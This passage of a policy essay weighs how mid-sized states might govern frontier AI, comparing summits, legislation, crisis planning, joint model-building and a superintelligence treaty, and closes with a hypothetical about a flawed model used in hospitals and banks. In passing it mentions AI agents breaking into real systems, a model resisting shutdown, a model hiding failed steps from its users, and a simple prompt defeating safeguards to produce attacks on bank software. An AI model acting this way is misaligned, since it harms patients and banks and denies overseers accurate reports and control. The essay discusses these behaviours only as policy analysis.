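| United States | Voluntary federal framework; binding state laws; export controls | Large frontier developers, under state law | Developers; federal agencies by agreement | Up to $1 million per violation in California; export controls can block a model | Leads Pax Silica; opposes global governance of AI |
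| European Union | Binding regulation with a voluntary code | Providers that sell general-purpose models in the EU | Developers; the AI Office can also test | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Ratified the Council of Europe convention; seeks a wider pact |
| South Korea | Binding general law | AI businesses, including foreign ones that affect the Korean market | Developers assess their own largest models | Up to 30 million won, mostly deferred until January 2027; suspension of unsafe services | Co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit; co-founded the REAIM summits |
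| Japan | Promotion law and guidance | Government suppliers, through purchasing rules | A state institute by agreement; suppliers | None under the promotion law | Began the Hiroshima Process |
| United Kingdom | Sectoral laws and guidance; frontier bill postponed | Online platforms and other regulated businesses | AI Security Institute by agreement | None for model developers | Held the Bletchley summit; plans to make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency |
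| Canada | Strategy and voluntary code; AI bill lapsed | No model developers | A state institute by agreement | None for model developers | Signed the September call and the Paris Call; proposes a middle-power coalition |
| Singapore | Guidance and testing tools; some sectoral law | No model developers | Companies, with published methods; government testing | None for model developers | Leads joint testing in several languages |
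| Brazil | Binding rules for courts, elections and crime; general bill pending | Courts and distributors of campaign material, among others | Nobody has a binding duty yet | None for model developers until the bill passes | Spoke for 42 states in the talks on autonomous weapons |

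## Should mid-sized states convene or legislate?

Most mid-sized states have dealt with frontier developers by convening talks, and few have legislated. Explaining why they chose this approach does not show whether it was right.

The reasons these governments chose to convene are fairly clear. India wanted investment from its summit, and Britain wanted status as well as safety. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), adds that anxiety about access to frontier technology has made these governments less keen on strict rules. That anxiety would explain their restraint even if it were exaggerated, but it doesn't justify convening. Convening is justified only if a government worried about dangerous models does more about them that way than by putting the same effort into legislation.

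The argument for convening has five premises:

1. The gravest risks arise when a developer builds a model, outside these states' jurisdiction.
2. Their markets are too small to compel foreign developers.
3. Attempts to compel developers invite retaliation.
4. The technology changes faster than statutes.
5. Convening and norm-setting do change what developers and great powers do.

Therefore, convening is the better use of these states' effort.

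### Distance and market size

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 support the first premise, because they happened during developers' own tests, which foreign regulators had no clear power to supervise. An article on Canada's AI strategy in Just Security, an online law journal, concedes that middle powers have little control over the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly every mental task).

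But a lot of harm depends on how people use a model. A model that invents drug doses harms patients only if a hospital lets it influence prescriptions, and the hospital has to obey national law. National law offers less protection against a model that helps a criminal abroad attack the hospital's computers. So the gravest risks do mostly arise beyond the reach of a mid-sized state's laws, but governments also have to deal with the others, and ordinary legislation suits those quite well.

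Distance from AI laboratories is a problem for summits as well as legislation. A summit host has no more authority over a training run in California than a parliament does. Distance is therefore a reason to convene rather than legislate only if persuasion can influence laboratories that the law can't.

The more a rule costs a developer, the larger a state's market must be to make the developer comply. A company that would leave a small country rather than fund a €200 million safety programme would probably stay if it only had to appoint a local representative, as South Korea requires of the largest companies.

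Governments can also put pressure on a developer's customers. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Chile has fewer than 20 million people and has not passed its AI bill. Still, a label costs almost nothing and doesn't make the model behind it any safer. A small market can get small concessions, but the premise holds for expensive ones, such as changes to training.

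### Retaliation and speed

Canada's repeal of its digital tax is the clearest sign that the United States punishes rules it dislikes. The United States can also bring unrelated subjects into negotiations. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht recalled that in December 2025 American negotiators had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. European governments have even more to lose, because they rely on the United States for intelligence and help defending Ukraine.

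However, the worst loss of access so far, the June cut-off of Anthropic's models, wasn't retaliation. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls it "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy". Countries with no AI law lost Fable 5 at the same moment as the EU, so their restraint hadn't protected them. A defender of convening can answer that a government already exposed to accidents shouldn't risk punishment as well. That seems right for rules that would cost American companies a lot. But it's hard to imagine a trade war over a law that makes hospitals record their software's errors, so the risk of retaliation is a reason to avoid certain laws, not legislation in general.

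Statutes become outdated quickly. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes the EU's AI Act as a snapshot of assumptions from 2023. South Korea's compute threshold looked out of date within a year of taking effect.

The usual way to keep a law current is to put the principle in a statute and the details in regulations that ministers can revise. Most mid-sized states have not done this. Only six of the 101 documents that Schwab and colleagues examined were regulations of this kind, and only one of the six, South Korea's decree, belonged to a general AI law. This is partly a drafting failure that governments could correct. Some duties, such as reporting a death within 15 days, need little updating anyway.

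Summit texts go out of date too, as the Seoul plan for risk thresholds did. But an outdated declaration does no harm, whereas companies have to obey an outdated law until legislators repeal it.

### Whether convening changes conduct

The case for convening depends most on the claim that it works. The best evidence is the Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks, since California later made publication compulsory. Expertise also gives a state some influence. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, the minister responsible, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, which planned to publish its best practice in July. This is influence over other governments, but it doesn't show that Anthropic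 changed anything.

The objection is that these effects are shallow, because most frameworks demand little and the current US administration has refused the stronger summit texts. Wilkinson and colleagues think better summits or clearer principles can't fix this, because the main players want different things. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models.

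Supporters of convening can reply that norms take years to spread and that the Seoul summit eventually produced results. But if every government had preferred convening to legislating, developers would still be free to ignore their own frameworks. Convening has changed what companies publish and what governments know, but there is little evidence yet that it has changed how developers train models.

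### Whether the two compete

Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would need a sixth, unstated premise that legislating uses up something a state needs for convening. If it doesn't, a government could do both.

Leicht argues that such a trade-off exists, but mainly for AI safety advocates. They have limited staff and money, and he thinks they lose credibility on other subjects when they campaign to regulate foreign developers. Governments are in a different position because they usually have diplomats to run summits and separate lawyers to draft bills.

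Several hosts have convened and legislated at nearly the same time. Britain's Online Safety Act became law six days before the Bletchley summit opened. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and enacted its AI Basic Act the following January. India issued binding rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, the same day EU governments received India's revised summit declaration. Japan passed its AI promotion law while the OECD was collecting the first reports under the Hiroshima code. France could host the Paris summit without writing its own AI law because the EU already had one.

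These cases suggest that officials' time isn't the main constraint, at least for large and rich states. A ministry with a dozen people working on technology might have to choose between convening and legislating. The cases are weaker evidence about developers' goodwill, because most of these laws require little or nothing of frontier developers, and Britain postponed the bill that would have required more. That goodwill may still be more durable than ministers fear. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both joined President Macron's meeting in November 2026, while the European Commission was questioning their companies about the summer's incidents.

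Convening may hinder legislation mainly for political reasons, because a minister who has just signed a declaration can claim to have acted. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* criticises Canada for presenting itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative without a functioning AI law.

Some instruments combine convening and legislating. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, a Lowy Institute article republished in Chinese by the site Huxiu, describes how regional groups are writing AI provisions into trade agreements, as ASEAN is doing in its Digital Economy Framework Agreement. A state that breaks such an agreement can lose trade benefits, which is a stronger incentive to comply than a summit can offer. But the article's example of binding terms, an agreement between Singapore and Australia, covers data flows, which are much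 easier to agree on than limits on frontier models. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, also wants middle powers to combine approaches by reforming old institutions, agreeing on new norms, building smaller networks and increasing their own power at the same time.

### Governing use and closing legal gaps

Leicht thinks neither convening nor legislating can give mid-sized states influence over how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He thinks these states should concentrate on how their own societies use it.

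Part of his reasoning is political. He expects that if a European rule becomes burdensome, the developer will ask the US government for help and get it. He also thinks trying to regulate backfires, because American opponents can then dismiss safety measures as "European-style" regulation.

Leicht also thinks that mid-sized states will suffer some harms first. Criminals will see their citizens as rich and poorly defended targets. If AI replaces workers, the revenue may go to American companies that these governments can't tax. He recommends that they spend on defences against misuse and on adopting AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) calls adoption the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. To secure access to AI models, Leicht proposes that a country offer a developer a large data centre within a year or two, and ask in return for the same models that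 American customers get. The developer would then have its own reason to lobby Washington against cutting off that access.

The main objection is that good use can't make up for a dangerous model. A hospital can check the model's advice on doses, but it can't find out whether the model would resist being shut down, and the hospital's precautions won't stop an attacker elsewhere. It is also too early to judge Leicht's forecast about enforcement, because the Commission has not yet imposed anything burdensome on an American developer under the AI Act.

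Schwab and colleagues reply that these states have already made the change Leicht recommends, since most of their rules concern procurement, platforms, banks and public services. They would rather complete the existing rules. For instance, a parliament could amend its testing institute's mandate to let the institute act on its findings, without waiting for a treaty on which capabilities to ban.

Dubai's financial free zone has already fixed a problem of this sort. Its 2023 data protection rules allowed certain commercial uses of AI only with certification, and in 2026 it set up the certification scheme. A state without enough leverage of its own could also collect reports of serious incidents and pass them to the European AI Office, which has more leverage.

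This plan is cheap, but it won't reach a developer that refuses to cooperate or leaves. It could also lead developers to stop giving an institute voluntary access to unreleased models, so a sensible law would attach consequences only to models already in use in the country, not to testing before release.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on global rules only after a disaster makes inaction too damaging. They point out that the Chernobyl accident led to international norms on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry attacks of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their cybersecurity agencies.

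The proposal is to prepare governments for a crisis, not to encourage one. Diplomats would draft treaties in advance, with agreed red lines. Testing institutes would get formal emergency powers and clear conditions for using them, and developers would need working procedures for shutting a model down. Rival governments would keep private channels open, like the Cold War hotlines. In the case studies supporting the proposal, responses worked best when institutions and expertise already existed.

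A crisis can also produce bad rules or none, an objection the paper accepts. It cites the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary case.

The summer of 2026 was a small test of the theory that a crisis leads to stronger AI governance. AI agents broke into real systems, including American government websites, and on 29 September the leading developers signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The incidents had some effect, since they also contributed to two calls from mid-sized states and came shortly before a narrow agreement between the United States and China. Arguably the damage was too small to count as a crisis, but if every disappointing response is explained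 this way, no evidence could count against the theory.

### Building frontier models together

A more ambitious option is for mid-sized states to end their dependence by building frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes this for what it calls "AI bridge powers", since none of them can catch up alone.

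Mid-sized states have more resources when they work together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that their combined existing and planned computing power would probably be enough to train a frontier model within a few years, and finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to these countries. The plan to develop such a model jointly has precedents in CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. If it worked, frontier training would no longer all happen outside these states' jurisdiction, because they would have a frontier developer of their own to regulate.

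The blueprint admits that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment. Leicht's rough guess is $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on chips and data centres, about $65 billion on staff, and about $80 billion on subsidies to keep voters from turning against the project. The project would need about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to export. Washington could also break up the coalition by offering one member, perhaps Britain, investment and an exemption from export controls.

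Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would agree to pay and doesn't expect the project to happen. Forethought, a research group, also advises middle powers against developing frontier models because catching up looks so hard. Another objection concerns safety, since a new frontier developer would add a competitor to the race.

A cheaper option is to form the coalition without building a model. guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that these states combine their positions in the supply chain to bargain for access to American models. If the coalition fell apart, they would at least not have spent $500 billion. Winter-Levy partly supports this, finding that control of a step in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, especially if progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap ones. But a coalition might have to choose between bargaining for access and bargaining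 for safety.

### A treaty to deter superintelligence

The most drastic proposal, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, is that mid-sized states should prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The organisations argue that the first country to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead over all others, if it didn't lose control of the technology first, and that mid-sized states would then be at its mercy.

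Members of the proposed treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, all members would respond together, moving from tighter export controls to sanctions and eventually full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Few international lawyers would accept that reading of self-defence today.

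The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea produce more than a fifth of the world's GDP but have only about 9 percent of its people. India alone would fill the gap, but its government insists on each nation's right to shape its own AI. Without India, the coalition would need several other very populous countries, and many of these are asking for more access to AI.

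The plan is meant to push the great powers into a separate verification system, such as the one designed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI argues that even a partial coalition could deter development elsewhere if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud services. Mid-sized states, notably the Netherlands and Taiwan, control some of these resources, but the United States controls many of them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that states might favour a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. If so, the treaty would face less resistance than its critics assume.

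Leicht admires the proposal's honesty about what stopping superintelligence would take, but calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Each member would gain a lot by defecting, and the United States could pressure them one at a time. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for members that leave, but these would also discourage countries from joining. The case for the treaty depends on how likely one thinks extinction or permanent domination is. A government that puts the chance at 1 in 10 might consider risking its security ties for the treaty, but one that puts it at 1 in 10,000 won't.

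### A dangerous model in hospitals and banks

Suppose a country of 20 million people, outside the EU and with no frontier developer, buys an American model. Forty hospitals use it to summarise patients' notes and suggest doses, and five banks use it to detect fraud and write software. A foreign testing institute then reports that the model sometimes hides a step that went wrong on long tasks. It also reports that a simple prompt can get past the model's safeguards and make it write working attacks on the kind of software banks run.

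In the first week, Leicht's advice is the most useful. The health ministry can tell hospitals to have a clinician check every dose, and the bank supervisor can tell banks to repair their software and review what the model wrote. Banks will probably obey, because the supervisor can take away their licences. Hospitals might also switch to another model, which would be easy if a cheap open-weight one were nearly as good but dangerous if it were much worse. These steps deal reasonably well with the hidden errors but only partly protect the banks, since criminals in other countries can still use the model to look for new weaknesses.

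Over the next year, the government could close the gaps that the episode exposed. It learned of the faults from foreigners, so it needs a law that makes hospitals and banks report serious failures by a deadline. One office should receive all the reports, because a wrong dose at a hospital and a missed fraud at a bank may have the same cause, and neither sector's regulator would notice the pattern alone. The law could also let that office suspend a model's use in public services after a bad test result.

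The law shouldn't require so much that the developer leaves. If the developer earns as much per person here as in the earlier hypothetical EU example, it makes about €89 million a year. It would leave if the country demanded a €200 million safety programme, but it would probably spend €5 million on answering questions and testing the model in the local language.

Convening could win more concessions from the company. Five countries of this size, with 100 million people between them, could refuse to buy the model for their hospitals until the company fixes both faults. Brookings recommends similar binding joint procurement for industrial AI. The meeting would be more likely to succeed if the host brought a year of incident reports, which it would have only if it had already passed the law. Without evidence or a shared purchasing condition, the company might only promise to look into the matter.

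Preparing for a crisis would take little effort. The government could decide now who may disconnect the model from the banks, who calls the developer at night and what evidence they need. If an attack spread through several countries' banks, the government could support a treaty text that was ready to sign. But these plans wouldn't remove either fault before then.

The two largest projects don't suit this problem. If the country joined the EU, Canada and Australia in building a frontier model and they split Leicht's $500 billion by population, its share would be nearly $19 billion, or more than $900 per inhabitant. Leicht thinks such a project might have a frontier model two years after launch, and that model could have the same faults. The treaty against superintelligence is about future systems, and unless the United States joined, its ban on AI services from outsiders would deprive the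 hospitals of the American model.

None of the affordable options repairs the safeguards for everyone. Only the developer can do that, though the US government could order it to, so the country still needs a way to persuade one of them. But its doctors and bank supervisors can start work without either's agreement, and its diplomats could present what they learn at the next meeting.
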